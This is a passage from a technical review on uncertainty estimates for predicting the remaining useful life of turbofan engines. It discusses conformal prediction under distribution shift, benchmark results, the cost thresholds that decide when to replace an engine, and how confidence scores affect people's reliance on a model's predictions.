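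An airline can get a guarantee for a particular group of engines by calibrating on that group alone, but each group must then meet the minimum number in the table. Three flight lengths and four engine types make 12 groups, and 95 per cent intervals for all of them would require at least 228 calibration engines, while N-CMAPSS has 128 engines in total. The airline must also know an engine's group before making the prediction. It can therefore group engines by flight length but not by fault, which is unknown until someone opens the engine.

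It is also unknown which engines are truly near failure. Grouping engines by predicted RUL does not solve this, because an engine with ten flights left and a prediction of 80 would go into the long-life group. That group could have excellent average coverage even if the true RUL of each of its few engines near failure fell outside the predicted interval.

An airline can get a guarantee for those engines by using 19 calibration engines. For each one, an engineer picks a random moment in its last 30 flights and records the predicted RUL. If the largest of the 19 predictions is 52, the airline treats every engine with a prediction of 52 or less as possibly within 30 flights of failure. By the same argument from ranks, an engine checked at a random moment in its last 30 flights has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being missed by this rule.

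However, the rule will also apply to many engines with 40 or 50 flights left. A 1 in 20 chance of missing an engine about to fail is also far too high for most safety decisions. Reducing it to 1 in 1,000 takes 999 run-to-failure engines. An airline that wants to be 95 per cent confident of that rate with its own calibration set needs about 3,000, as many as it would need to test the network's predictions directly.

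## Faults and conditions absent from the training data

The guarantees of conformal prediction cover engines from the same population as the calibration engines. Maintainers need the least help with those, because workshops have already opened engines that wore out in the same way. They need more help with an engine whose fault nobody has recorded. The network will still produce an estimate, such as 40 flights, but the maintainer has no past cases to compare it with. If the interval widens, it warns the maintainer, who doesn't have to understand the network. If it stays narrow, an estimate of 40 ± 13 is more dangerous than a bare 40, because the interval makes a wrong figure look verified.

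### Changed readings and changed relations

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything in the training data. Let x be an engine's readings and y its RUL. The two occur together with probability

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x),

where p(x) describes how common each set of readings is, and p(y | x) describes how long engines with those readings last. Either factor can change.

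Suppose an airline starts flying to hotter airports. Hot-day readings become more common, so p(x) changes. If an engine with given hot-day readings lasts as long as it would have before, p(y | x) stays the same, and the change is a covariate shift. If the training data contain no hot days at all, the network also has to extrapolate.

Suppose a network was trained only on engines with worn compressors, and an engine then develops a worn fan. Its readings may match those of an engine whose compressor has 40 flights left, although the fan will last only 15. The readings resemble the training data, but their relation to RUL has changed, which is a conditional shift. New operating conditions can also cause this. For example, sand at a desert airfield might wear the blades faster, so an engine with ordinary readings would have fewer flights left than one with the same readings elsewhere.

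### Why past data cannot guarantee coverage

No method that learns only from past data can guarantee coverage under a conditional shift. The engine with the worn fan is an example. Fans with this wear might last another 40 flights, or they might last only 15. The training records contain no worn fans, so they would be identical in both cases, and so would the readings from the engine at the gate. Any method must therefore report the same interval in both. An interval of 40 ± 13 flights would be right in the first case and wrong for every such engine in the second. The only interval that is safe in every possible case runs from zero to the longest life an engine could have, which is too wide to help a planner.

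*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) states that conformal methods cannot ensure coverage on arbitrary new data. It also notes that the loss of coverage cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in the old data and in the new data. If 10 per cent of a fleet has a new fault and the rest is unchanged, that distance is at most 0.1, so 95 per cent coverage falls to 85 per cent at worst. That limit applies to the fleet as a whole, and coverage for the engines with the new fault could be zero.

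Coverage is easier to maintain when every fault is known and only the proportions change. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to estimate which group a new case belongs to, then use its estimates to weight the calibration groups. Suppose an airline has 99 calibration engines with compressor faults and 19 with fan faults, and intervals of ±20 flights cover 95 of the compressor engines and ten of the fan engines. The method adds one to each group's size, giving coverage of 95/100 and 10/20. If one engine in ten has a fan fault, the weighted coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, so ±20 is enough for 90 per cent. If half the engines have fan faults, weighted coverage falls to 0.725, and the method widens the intervals until it reaches 0.9 again.

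This method requires a classifier whose probabilities are right on average for the new fleet. Wang and colleagues tested the method on images and language models, not machines. It also cannot help with a fault missing from the calibration set, because the set has no residuals from that fault to weight.

### Three engines outside the training range

The impossibility result leaves open whether intervals widen in practice. Basora and colleagues could check this because turbine wear in three of their 21 simulated test engines followed paths outside the range of the training engines. They compared the entropy of the predictions, which for a Gaussian distribution increases with the standard deviation. All six methods gave these three engines slightly lower entropy than the other test engines, so the predictions were slightly less uncertain for the engines that the training data covered least.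 Two of the three were among the five engines with the largest errors.

The training set contained engines with fan faults, and the networks made their largest training errors on them, so they learned to predict wide distributions for that fault. The wide distributions they later gave other engines with fan faults therefore do not show that they could recognise an unfamiliar fault.

Some of the difference in entropy may come from the comparison group, because the ordinary test engines seem to have included those with fan faults, which had by far the widest distributions, at 12.9 flights on average. The averages for the two sets that contained the three unusual engines were 7.3 and 7.7 flights. A fairer test would compare the three engines only with others from the same two sets. Even so, the distributions did not widen enough to match the errors, and Basora and colleagues conclude that none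 of the methods was particularly robust in such cases.

When the uncertainty for two other engines was split, the epistemic part was small, which helps to explain this. Only the epistemic part is meant to grow when an engine is unfamiliar. Suppose the aleatoric standard deviation is 8 flights and the epistemic one is 2. The 95 per cent interval is then about ±16.2 flights. If the epistemic part doubles, the interval grows only to ±17.5, which a planner would hardly notice. The aleatoric part may not grow enough to compensate, because the network extrapolates it from familiar wear.

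Nemani and colleagues used one of the same three engines, unit 11 of the second N-CMAPSS set, in a separate comparison. They found that an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and the distance-preserving SNGP all tended to be overconfident, particularly on that engine. SNGP's result is the most discouraging, because its inventors designed it to give high uncertainty far from the training data.

### Uncertainty that levels off while error grows

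SNGP did better on an artificial problem with two inputs. Nemani and colleagues trained several models on two separate clusters of 400 points each, then tested them on 200 points far from both clusters. SNGP and an ordinary Gaussian process gave the distant points high uncertainty, but Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble gave them low uncertainty. For those two methods, uncertainty seemed to depend mostly on how close a point was to an imaginary boundary between the clusters, and little on its distance from the data. A network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, but without SNGP's constraint on distances, failed in the same way.

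Even when a method's uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, it may not grow enough. In another example, Nemani and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to eight noisy points on a sine wave. Between −5 and 5, its 90 per cent intervals contained about 95 per cent of the test points, so it was slightly too cautious. When they extended the test range to between −15 and 15, the model became overconfident, because its uncertainty levelled off at a certain distance from the data while its errors could keep growing. They call for engineers to establish how far from the data the uncertainty estimates can be trusted, and note that very little work has been done on this.

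Their study of real batteries is more encouraging. They predicted how many charging cycles a lithium-ion cell would last before its capacity fell to 80 per cent of its nominal value, using data from its first 100 cycles. They trained on 41 cells and tested on three other groups of 43, 40 and 45 cells. The last two groups differed considerably from the training cells.

| Method | Error: primary | Error: secondary | Error: tertiary | Calibration error: primary | Calibration error: secondary | Calibration error: tertiary |
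|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 137 cycles | 205 | 184 | 10.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 150 cycles | 194 | 195 | 24.4% | 9.5% | 22.6% |
| SNGP | 148 cycles | 249 | 259 | 21.5% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gaussian process | 141 cycles | 319 | 407 | 6.9% | 10.4% | 8.0% |

The Gaussian process's error almost tripled from the primary to the tertiary cells, but its calibration error barely changed because its intervals widened along with its errors. The ensemble and SNGP also assigned large uncertainty to most tertiary cells. SNGP's calibration improved, probably because its intervals were too wide for the familiar cells but fit the larger errors on the unfamiliar ones. Dropout was generally overconfident.

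For these cells, three of the four methods gave the kind of warning a maintainer needs. But all 169 cells were the same model and differed mainly in how fast they were charged and how long they had been stored, so the test is closer to a change in operating conditions than to a new fault.

### Twelve methods and three degrees of shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It compares 12 methods of estimating uncertainty on seven engineering datasets: concrete strength, building heating, power plant output, yacht hull resistance, wear in a ship's gas turbine, turbofan RUL and an air-quality sensor. Each method's intervals were meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The team tuned every method on training data alone, as an airline would have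 to, and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

They tested each method under three conditions. Without shift, they split the data at random, keeping all the data from each turbofan engine together. Under soft shift, the training and test data overlapped but in different proportions. For power plants, an hour one standard deviation cooler than average had an 82 per cent chance of going into the training data, and an hour one standard deviation warmer had an 18 per cent chance. Under hard shift, they trained on one range and tested on another. They trained models on concrete up to 28 days old to predict the strength of older concrete, and on a plant's coolest hours to predict its output in the hottest. The turbofan and air-quality data had no such range to exceed, so they tested the turbofan models on a fault absent from the training data and the air-quality models on winter data after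 training on none.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Interval width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Boosted trees, mean and variance | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Random forest, quantiles | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26% |
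| Boosted trees, quantiles | 81% | 81% | 48% | 25% |
| Neural network, quantiles | 90% | 85% | 46% | 27% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 95% | 88%, where it answered | 36% |

The coverage figures are averages over the datasets, and the widths are shares of the full range of values to be predicted. Without shift, the four conformal methods had at least 94.6 per cent coverage on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 per cent for the 11 methods that always gave an interval, so their 95 per cent intervals missed the true value in at least a quarter of cases, and often in more than half.

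Soft shift did less damage on average, but most methods' coverage was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the worst subgroup than overall. The ensemble's coverage, for example, was 91 per cent overall and 81 per cent in its worst subgroup. For three of the datasets, the worst subgroup was the part of the test data furthest from the training data.

No method was reliably better than the others under hard shift, although seven datasets are too few to detect moderate differences. Tuning did not help either. Settings that improved a method's intervals on held-out training data also tended to improve them without shift and under soft shift, but improvement on the held-out data had a correlation of only 0.04 with improvement under hard shift. An engineer therefore cannot use the available data to choose the method that will work best on unfamiliar equipment.

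The air-quality sensor is the only case with field measurements over time. A Gaussian process trained on data from before December covered only 69 to 74 per cent of hours in each month from December to March. On held-out hours from before December, all four methods examined month by month covered 93 to 97 per cent, so validation gave no sign of the winter drop in coverage.

### An unseen turbofan fault

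For the turbofan test, Lawal and colleagues trained on FD001, where every engine has a worn compressor, and tested on FD003, which adds fan wear. Both subsets have the same operating condition, so their sensor readings overlap widely. The shift between them is mostly conditional, and it resembles what a maintainer faces when a fault is missing from the records.

The results were much better than for extrapolation. The 11 methods that always gave a prediction covered between 53 and 99 per cent of the turbofan readings. Split conformal prediction covered 94 per cent, and the conformal Gaussian process had the highest coverage. The shift made the typical error about 1.4 times as large, compared with 70 times for the yacht. Across all the datasets, coverage fell most where errors grew most, so the fan fault probably did less harm because it changed the predictions less.

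These figures count in favour of uncertainty estimates, but three features of the test make it easier than it sounds. Many readings are at the 125-flight cap, which makes them easy to cover. If they make up 45 per cent of the total and a model covers all of them, overall coverage of 80 per cent means coverage of only 64 per cent for the rest. FD003 also has two fault types, and any of its engines with only a worn compressor would be familiar to the model. Finally, the test involves only one unfamiliar fault in one simulator. The two-worlds argument still applies, and another fault with the same readings but a shorter remaining life would have given worse coverage.

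Coverage in the same data also depended on keeping the training and calibration engines separate. When Lawal and colleagues mixed readings from the same engines across the two sets, split conformal coverage on new engines fell from 96 to 90 per cent, even without shift. In the worst RUL band it fell from 90 to 78 per cent, and the intervals were about a quarter narrower, so they looked better. Lawal and colleagues' preferred split left about 14 engines for calibration, fewer than the 19 needed for a strict 95 per cent guarantee.

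### How the intervals fail

Methods based on decision trees fail outside the training range because their predictions stop changing there. A tree sorts cases with a series of thresholds, such as whether exhaust temperature is above 600 degrees, and gives every case beyond its last threshold the same answer. In the heating data, models learned from buildings whose window area was up to 25 per cent of the floor area, then predicted the heating load at 40 per cent. The random forest predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre at both 25 and 40 per cent, but the true average at 40 per cent was 25.4. Its interval did not change either, and contained the true value in only 2 per cent of cases. Conformal calibration raised the coverage of tree-based methods to no more than 4 per cent, because it widens an interval by an amount learned from cases where the predictions were good.

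Gaussian processes can keep their coverage by widening their intervals until they are barely informative. On the ship turbine data, a Gaussian process with its default kernel covered every test case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of the predicted quantity. For an RUL between 0 and 125 flights, the interval would be 250 flights wide. The kernel controls how fast the intervals widen, and past data do not show which kernel to choose. Tuning cut the conformal Gaussian process's coverage from 100 to 54 per cent on the ship turbine data, but raised it from 25 to 72 per cent on the heating data.

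Deep ensembles rank their errors fairly well but understate them. Under hard shift, the median correlation between the width of an ensemble's interval and the size of its error was 0.65, yet the intervals covered only 60 per cent of cases. A maintainer could still use the widths to decide which engines to inspect first. Multiplying all the widths by a suitable factor might restore coverage, but finding that factor requires failure data from the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to the old data would work.

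### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction addresses covariate shift by giving more influence to calibration engines that resemble the new ones. Each calibration residual gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is how much more common its readings are in the new data than in the old. A classifier can estimate this. If it learns from equal numbers of old and new readings and gives a reading an 80 per cent chance of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the weights are correct and p(y | x) has not changed, the coverage guarantee holds again.

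The new engine also gets a weight, and because its residual is unknown, the method treats that residual as infinitely large. Suppose there are 99 calibration engines, each with a weight of 1. If the new engine's weight is also 1, it has 1 per cent of the total, and the method can find a finite 95 per cent interval from the other residuals. If its weight is 8, it has 8/107, or 7.5 per cent. The calibration engines then have only 92.5 per cent, which is less than the required 95, so the interval becomes infinite. In that case the method abstains, meaning that it makes no prediction and the case goes to a person or another procedure. In this example, it abstains whenever the new engine's weight exceeds about 5.2.

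Uneven weights also reduce the amount of useful calibration data. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If 90 engines each have a weight of 0.1 and ten each have a weight of 5, the effective sample size of the 100 engines is about 14.

Lawal and colleagues applied the weighting to conformalised quantile regression. The method abstained on an average of 85 per cent of test cases under hard shift across the seven datasets.

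| Dataset | Abstained, no shift | Abstained, soft shift | Abstained, hard shift | Coverage where it answered, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1% | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Heating | 0% | 54% | 100% | none answered |
| Power plant | 0% | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 31% | 76% | 100% | none answered |
| Ship turbine | 0% | 0% | 100% | none answered |
| Turbofan | 0% | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air-quality sensor | 0% | 0% | 68% | 95% |

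### Whether abstaining counts as success

There is a good case for abstaining when conditions are absent from the training data. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, the 95 per cent intervals from methods that always answered contained the true value in an average of only 46 per cent of cases. The weighted method abstained on 98 per cent of those cases. An engineer who gets no answer knows to inspect the engine or fall back on the fixed maintenance schedule, but one who gets a wrong interval has no reason to do either. Lawal and colleagues consider abstention appropriate when the calibration data contain no information about the new conditions.

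However, a program that refused to answer for every engine would never be wrong, so abstention is useful only if the method abstains on unfamiliar cases and answers familiar ones. The method did this very well on the power plant and the ship turbine, where it answered every case without shift and almost none under hard shift. It did poorly on the yacht data, where it abstained on 31 per cent of familiar cases because the calibration set was too small. Better estimates of the weights would not have solved this problem. Under soft shift, exact weights were available for six datasets, and using them raised abstention slightly, from 26 to 28 per cent. The method gave few intervals under hard shift, and a third of those for concrete missed the true value.

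The turbofan result matters most for maintenance. The method went from giving an interval for every reading to abstaining on 37 per cent of readings from the subset with the unseen fault, which would alert an engineer that something in the fleet had changed. The intervals it gave for the other 63 per cent had 97 per cent coverage, but nothing guaranteed this. The weights depend only on the readings, so a fault that produces familiar readings gets an ordinary interval no matter how soon the engine will fail.

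The method also needs a batch of new readings before it can calculate weights. In this experiment, the classifier learned from the whole test set, which included many engines from the subset with the new fault. When a fault first appears at an airline, only one engine among hundreds has it, so the classifier would have much less to learn from. Weighted conformal prediction therefore looks more useful when a whole fleet moves to new conditions than when a single engine develops a new fault.

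Lawal and colleagues point out that abstention "transfers the decision rather than resolving the uncertainty". They conclude that any guarantee beyond the data must come from another source, such as a physical law or a few measurements from the new conditions. For an engine, a physical law might limit how fast a crack can grow, which would rule out some of the possibilities consistent with the training data.

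### Flagging unknown faults in bearings

The most favourable evidence comes from fault diagnosis. *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Droguett and colleagues, 2021) trained a Bayesian neural network on vibration from healthy bearings and bearings with three types of fault, but not from bearings with damaged balls. It then tested the network on the ball faults, on random numbers, and on signals with four types of simulated sensor fault, including drift. If the network's diagnoses of a signal vary too much between draws of its weights, it passes the signal to an expert.

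An engineer can set the uncertainty threshold for detecting unfamiliar signals without examples of unknown faults. The engineer discards the most uncertain familiar signals until errors on the rest are acceptably low, and uses the uncertainty at that point as the threshold. The team reports that the approach effectively detected unfamiliar signals while still diagnosing the known faults.

*Towards trustworthy machine fault diagnosis* (Zhou, Han and Droguett, 2022) also splits the uncertainty into its two parts and uses the epistemic part to indicate how far a signal differs from the training data. It reports competitive results in several unseen scenarios. *Towards trustworthy rotating machinery fault diagnosis via attention uncertainty in transformer* (2023) places probability distributions on a transformer's attention weights and reports success in three out-of-distribution scenarios. *Trustworthy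 Fault Diagnosis with Uncertainty Estimation Through Evidential Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that ordinary networks can misclassify a new fault with high confidence.

These results show that uncertainty can reveal some unknown faults, but they may not carry over to RUL prediction. A damaged ball changes the vibration pattern, so the input differs from the training data. Fan wear can change an engine's temperatures and fuel flow in much the same way as other wear, so the input may not look unusual.

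Reusing bearings in training and testing, which inflates diagnosis scores, could also inflate the results of these tests. If the familiar test signals come from bearings used in training, the network might be reacting to a new bearing instead of the ball fault. Researchers could check this by adding new bearings with familiar faults to the test. If the network sent those to an expert as often as the ball faults, a maintainer would get a warning for almost every newly fitted bearing.

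## How maintenance rules and people use an uncertain prediction

An interval around an RUL estimate is useful only if it leads someone to a better decision. A planner who sees 40 ± 13 flights still has to decide whether to replace the engine now or wait, and needs a rule for how much risk to accept. When a person applies the rule, the outcome also depends on how they read the interval and whether they believe it.

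### When to postpone a replacement

Suppose the workshop can replace an engine today or at its next free slot, 20 flights from now. Waiting saves money because the airline gets 20 more flights out of the engine before paying for a replacement, but the engine may fail first. Let S be the saving, F the extra cost of a failure compared with a planned replacement, and p the probability that the engine fails before the next slot. On average, waiting costs pF and saves S, so the planner should wait only if

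pF < S, or equivalently p < S/F.

If a failure costs 20 times the saving, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05.

The planner calculates p, the chance of a failure before the next slot, from the predictive distribution. In this example, the distribution is Gaussian with a mean of 40 flights. If the standard deviation is 6.9 flights, as it was for the five networks in the earlier example, the next slot is 2.9 standard deviations below the mean and p is about 0.002, so the planner waits. If the standard deviation is 15 flights, the slot is 1.33 standard deviations below the mean and p is about 0.09, so the planner replaces the engine today. The planner switches from waiting to replacing when the standard deviation reaches about 12.2 flights.

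An overconfident network can lead the planner to the opposite choice. If the true standard deviation is 15 flights but the network outputs 6.9, the planner waits, expecting about two failures in every 1,000 such engines, but 91 fail. The table gives the average gain from each decision compared with replacing the engine today, in multiples of the saving S.

| Stated standard deviation | True standard deviation | Decision | Average gain |
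|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 flights | 6.9 flights | Wait | 0.96 |
| 6.9 flights | 15 flights | Wait | −0.82 |
| 15 flights | 15 flights | Replace | 0 |
| 15 flights | 6.9 flights | Replace | 0 (waiting would have gained 0.96) |

Too much caution costs slightly more money here than overconfidence, but overconfidence leads to nearly 50 times as many failures as the planner expected. An airline that cannot put a price on endangering passengers can set a separate upper limit on p, regardless of the saving.

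Small errors in the estimated uncertainty matter only when the risk is near the threshold. If the true standard deviation is 15 flights and the network estimates 12, the calculated risk is 0.048 and the planner wrongly waits. If the true standard deviation is 6.9 flights, an estimate of 12 is much further off, but the planner would make the same decision with the correct value.

### Thresholds that are too high

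A common rule in the literature sets the threshold at the cost of a planned replacement divided by the cost of a failure. This gave the 10 per cent threshold in the earlier example, where a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement. The rule assumes that waiting avoids the replacement, when waiting only delays it.

Suppose a planned replacement costs 100 units and engines last about 200 flights. Each flight then accounts for about 0.5 units of that cost, so delaying replacement by 20 flights saves about 10. If a failure costs 300 units in total, it costs 200 more than a planned replacement, which is 20 times the saving. The engine should therefore be replaced when its probability of failing during those 20 flights exceeds about 5 per cent, but the common rule of dividing replacement cost by failure cost gives a threshold of 100/300, or 33 per cent.

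Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, tested the common rule on 2,000 simulated components with an average life of 225 cycles. Every ten cycles, the rule compared the threshold with the predicted risk of failure before the next decision. At every cost ratio they tried, the best threshold was lower than the common one. They also varied the quality of the forecasts. For a component with 40 cycles left, estimates typically fell between 27 and 60 in the poorer set and between 34 and 46 in the better set. With the better forecasts, costs were lower under every rule they tested, and the choice of rule made little difference.

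The simulation assumed perfect calibration. Kamariotis and colleagues drew the forecast errors from a distribution with a known spread, then gave the planner that same spread as the stated uncertainty. The results therefore apply to a planner whose network is never overconfident.

Their second test used networks and other models that were trained on C-MAPSS and carry no such assurance. They trained four models on 80 of the 100 run-to-failure engines in FD001 and tested the resulting maintenance plans on the other 20. They scored each plan by the percentage by which its long-run cost per flight exceeded the cost with perfect foresight. When a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement, the best model, a recurrent network, scored 1.6 per cent. No engine failed, and the 20 engines together lost 70 of a possible 4,400 flights.

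This score is in money, so an airline can read the difference between two models as a saving. But 20 engines are too few to establish such a saving. A single failure would have raised the score from 1.6 to more than 40 per cent, and 20 engines without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

Kamariotis and colleagues then used the 80 training engines to find the threshold that would have cost least. For the recurrent network it was 0.85, far above any threshold the costs would justify. The models overstated the risk of failure, so when the network predicted a risk of 85 per cent, the real risk was much lower. The team corrected for this by choosing the threshold from outcomes, without recalibrating the network.

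However, the correction is sensitive to the exact threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.9 let two of the 80 training engines fail. If a failure costs 100 times as much as a planned replacement, those two failures more than triple the total cost.

### Ten years of a simulated fleet

The largest savings come from *Dynamic predictive maintenance for multiple components using data-driven probabilistic RUL prognostics* (Mitici, de Pater and colleagues, 2023), which used a network's probabilities directly to schedule engine replacements. The team trained a convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout on 568 C-MAPSS engines, then used it to plan replacements for a fleet of 50 engines drawn from another 141. Each engine flew once a day and had a maintenance slot every 10 to 20 days, and the workshop could replace one engine a day. A planned replacement cost 10 units, a failure cost 50,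 and an extra slot at short notice added 10. A program updated the forecasts and the schedule every ten days, and the team simulated ten years of operation 10,000 times.

For one engine, a new forecast changed the schedule. On day 791, the first free slot was day 815, and the network estimated a 7.7 per cent chance of failure before then. The expected cost of a failure was 50 × 0.077 = 3.85 units (the paper misprints this as 7.7), less than the 10 units for an extra slot, so the program did not add one. On day 801, new readings raised the chance to 26.5 per cent and the expected cost to 13.25 units, so the program added a slot that day to replace the engine.

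The plan cost 53 per cent less than time-based maintenance, which scheduled each engine's replacement using only its age and the lifetimes of past engines. Time-based maintenance led to about 62 failures per ten years, even though it replaced engines 76 flights too early on average. With the network's forecasts, only 26 engines failed across all 10,000 simulations. Perfect forecasts would have cut the cost by a further 14 per cent.

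These figures measure the value of having a forecast, since the alternative used no sensor readings. They do not isolate what the forecast's uncertainty added. The same limitation applies to *Predictive maintenance for multi-component systems of repairables with Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics* (de Pater and Mitici, 2021), which used a physics-based model to plan maintenance for aircraft cooling units. The plan cost 48 per cent less than waiting for failures and 30 per cent less than preventive maintenance.

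Mitici and colleagues also treated the network's probabilities as accurate. The 90 per cent intervals for the 141 engines contained the true RUL in 82 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the subset, so the network was somewhat overconfident. For one engine with 55 flights left, the network predicted 93, and none of the 1,000 dropout runs gave less than 62. The stated probability of failure within 55 flights was therefore zero, and the formula put the best replacement date ten flights after the engine would have failed.

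Later updates corrected the mistake. About 40 flights before the failure, the recommended date moved back to before the failure. When the engines had 25 flights left, the formula called for replacing most of them immediately. The low failure count is therefore due in large part to frequent updates and gradual wear. There would be less time for correction if a fault grew from nothing to failure in 20 flights, or if the workshop fixed its schedule two months ahead.

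The plan also depended on the least certain part of the forecast. Mitici and colleagues found that the best replacement date was usually close to the lower limit of the 99 per cent interval. This is because failure is so expensive. If an engine lasts about 200 flights, one more flight saves about 0.05 units of replacement cost, while a failure adds 40 units, so replacement is worthwhile once the risk of failure on a single flight exceeds about 1 in 800. Each of the 1,000 dropout runs counts for 1 in 1,000, so the one or two most pessimistic runs can set the date. A test on 141 engines is too small to check whether such low probabilities are right.

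Most Bayesian neural networks in prognostics still understate their uncertainty, often because of a poorly chosen dropout rate, according to *Rethinking RUL Prediction*, by Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou. The models that Kamariotis and colleagues tested, by contrast, overstated the risk. An airline therefore cannot apply a standard safety factor to every network, and has to find out which way its own network errs.

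Many planners would have no distribution to put into the formula, because a significant share of machine-learning papers report no uncertainty. The same three researchers found this in their 2025 review, *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*.

### Planning with the distribution or only the mean

Lee and Mitici (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for predictive aircraft maintenance using probabilistic Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics*, directly compared planning from the distribution with planning from a single number. They trained a dropout network on 130 engines from FD002 and used the other 130 for maintenance planning. The planner was a second network trained by reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from the costs of its decisions. Every 30 flights, it received the predicted probability of failure within one flight, two flights,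 and so on up to 30, and either scheduled a replacement within those 30 flights or waited. A planned replacement cost between 0.7 and 1 unit, depending on how much notice the workshop had, and a failure cost 2 units.

The table gives the average results over 3,000 flights.

| Strategy | Total cost | Failures | Replacements, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner with the full distribution | 17.84 | 0.62 | 14.89 |
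| Replace at the mean predicted RUL | 25.23 | 10.87 | 14.00 |
| Wait for every failure | 27.99 | 13.99 | 13.99 |
| Replace at the true RUL | 16.10 | 0 | 13.95 |

Using the distribution instead of the mean cut costs by 29 per cent and prevented most of the failures, but required about one more replacement in 3,000 flights. The learned planner removed engines an average of 13 flights before failure.

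But replacing an engine exactly at its mean predicted RUL is a poor strategy. Even with an unbiased forecast, about half the engines would fail first, and here more than three quarters did. A sensible planner with a single number would subtract a safety margin. Suppose every engine's forecast has a standard deviation of 15 flights, and the planner wants the risk of failure before a maintenance slot 20 flights away to be below 5 per cent. The planner can then wait for that slot if the estimate exceeds 20 + 1.645 × 15, or about 45 flights. This requires knowing the network's typical error, but not a separate uncertainty for each engine.

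Individual uncertainty estimates help only if forecasts are much more reliable for some engines than for others, as they were in this study. One engine had a standard deviation of 6.3 flights and an estimate that was off by one flight, while another had a standard deviation of 11.4 and an estimate that was off by 27. Lee and Mitici did not include a comparison with the mean minus a fixed margin, which would have measured how much such differences help a planner.

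Lee and Mitici's planner has the advantage of not needing calibrated probabilities. It learned from actual failures, so if a stated risk of 5 per cent usually meant 15 per cent, it could learn to schedule replacements at a lower stated risk. In three examples, it scheduled replacements at stated risks of 11, 7 and 1 per cent, and all three engines were replaced before they failed. A fixed threshold of 11 per cent would have let two of them fail. Lee and Mitici take this as evidence that the planner adapts to the shape of each forecast.

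That may be right, but they tested the planner on the same 130 engines it was trained on. Over 5,000 episodes, training would have used each engine roughly 500 times, so the planner may partly have learned how those particular engines behave. Testing it on new engines would be fairer. A learned planner also makes the process harder to follow. Mitici and colleagues later called this approach a black box and offered their own formula as an alternative that engineers can inspect.

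### What confidence scores and explanations do to reliance

Programs made all the decisions in those studies. When people decide, the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A display that makes people trust every prediction more does not achieve this. Such a display helps if the model is better than the people using it and hurts if the model is worse.

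In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether confidence scores and explanations help people judge when to rely on a model. They asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and education. Each worker practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, for a small payment that depended on accuracy. For each case, workers made their own prediction, then received information from a model and chose whose prediction to use. The researchers had checked that the model's confidence was well calibrated, and they selected cases evenly across confidence levels.

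Some workers saw a message saying how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. They followed the model more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, and perhaps slightly less often when it was below 60 per cent. Workers without the message followed it about equally often at every confidence level. The confidence score had this effect even when workers had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction.

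In a second experiment, nine workers saw Shapley values as coloured bars showing how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. They followed the model about equally often at all confidence levels, much like workers who had seen neither bars nor scores. Zhang and colleagues had hoped that in uncertain cases the bars would show no clear lean either way and so make people more cautious, but they found no sign of this.

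Neither display significantly improved the accuracy of the final predictions. On their own, the workers were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so a worker who overruled an uncertain prediction usually replaced it with one that was even less likely to be right.

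Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores could improve decisions when people know things the model does not. They tried to create that situation by hiding marital status from the model and telling crowd workers they had done so, but it made little difference. Maintenance workers may have more to add than the crowd workers did, because a mechanic can inspect the inside of an engine with a borescope, a small camera on a flexible tube.

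Suppose half of a network's predictions about engines are uncertain and right 60 per cent of the time, while the other half are right 90 per cent of the time. A mechanic who follows every prediction will be right 75 per cent of the time. If the mechanic replaces the uncertain predictions with guesses that are also right 60 per cent of the time, accuracy stays at 75 per cent. If the mechanic instead inspects those engines, and the inspections are right 95 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 92.5 per cent. The mechanic can use the confidence score to decide which engines are worth inspecting, but the score does not improve the mechanic's own judgement.

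The experiment had only nine people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. The result for explanations is especially tentative because it comes from a single group of nine and one kind of chart. The effect of confidence scores on reliance is more secure because it was large enough to detect in a small sample and appeared with two versions of the model.

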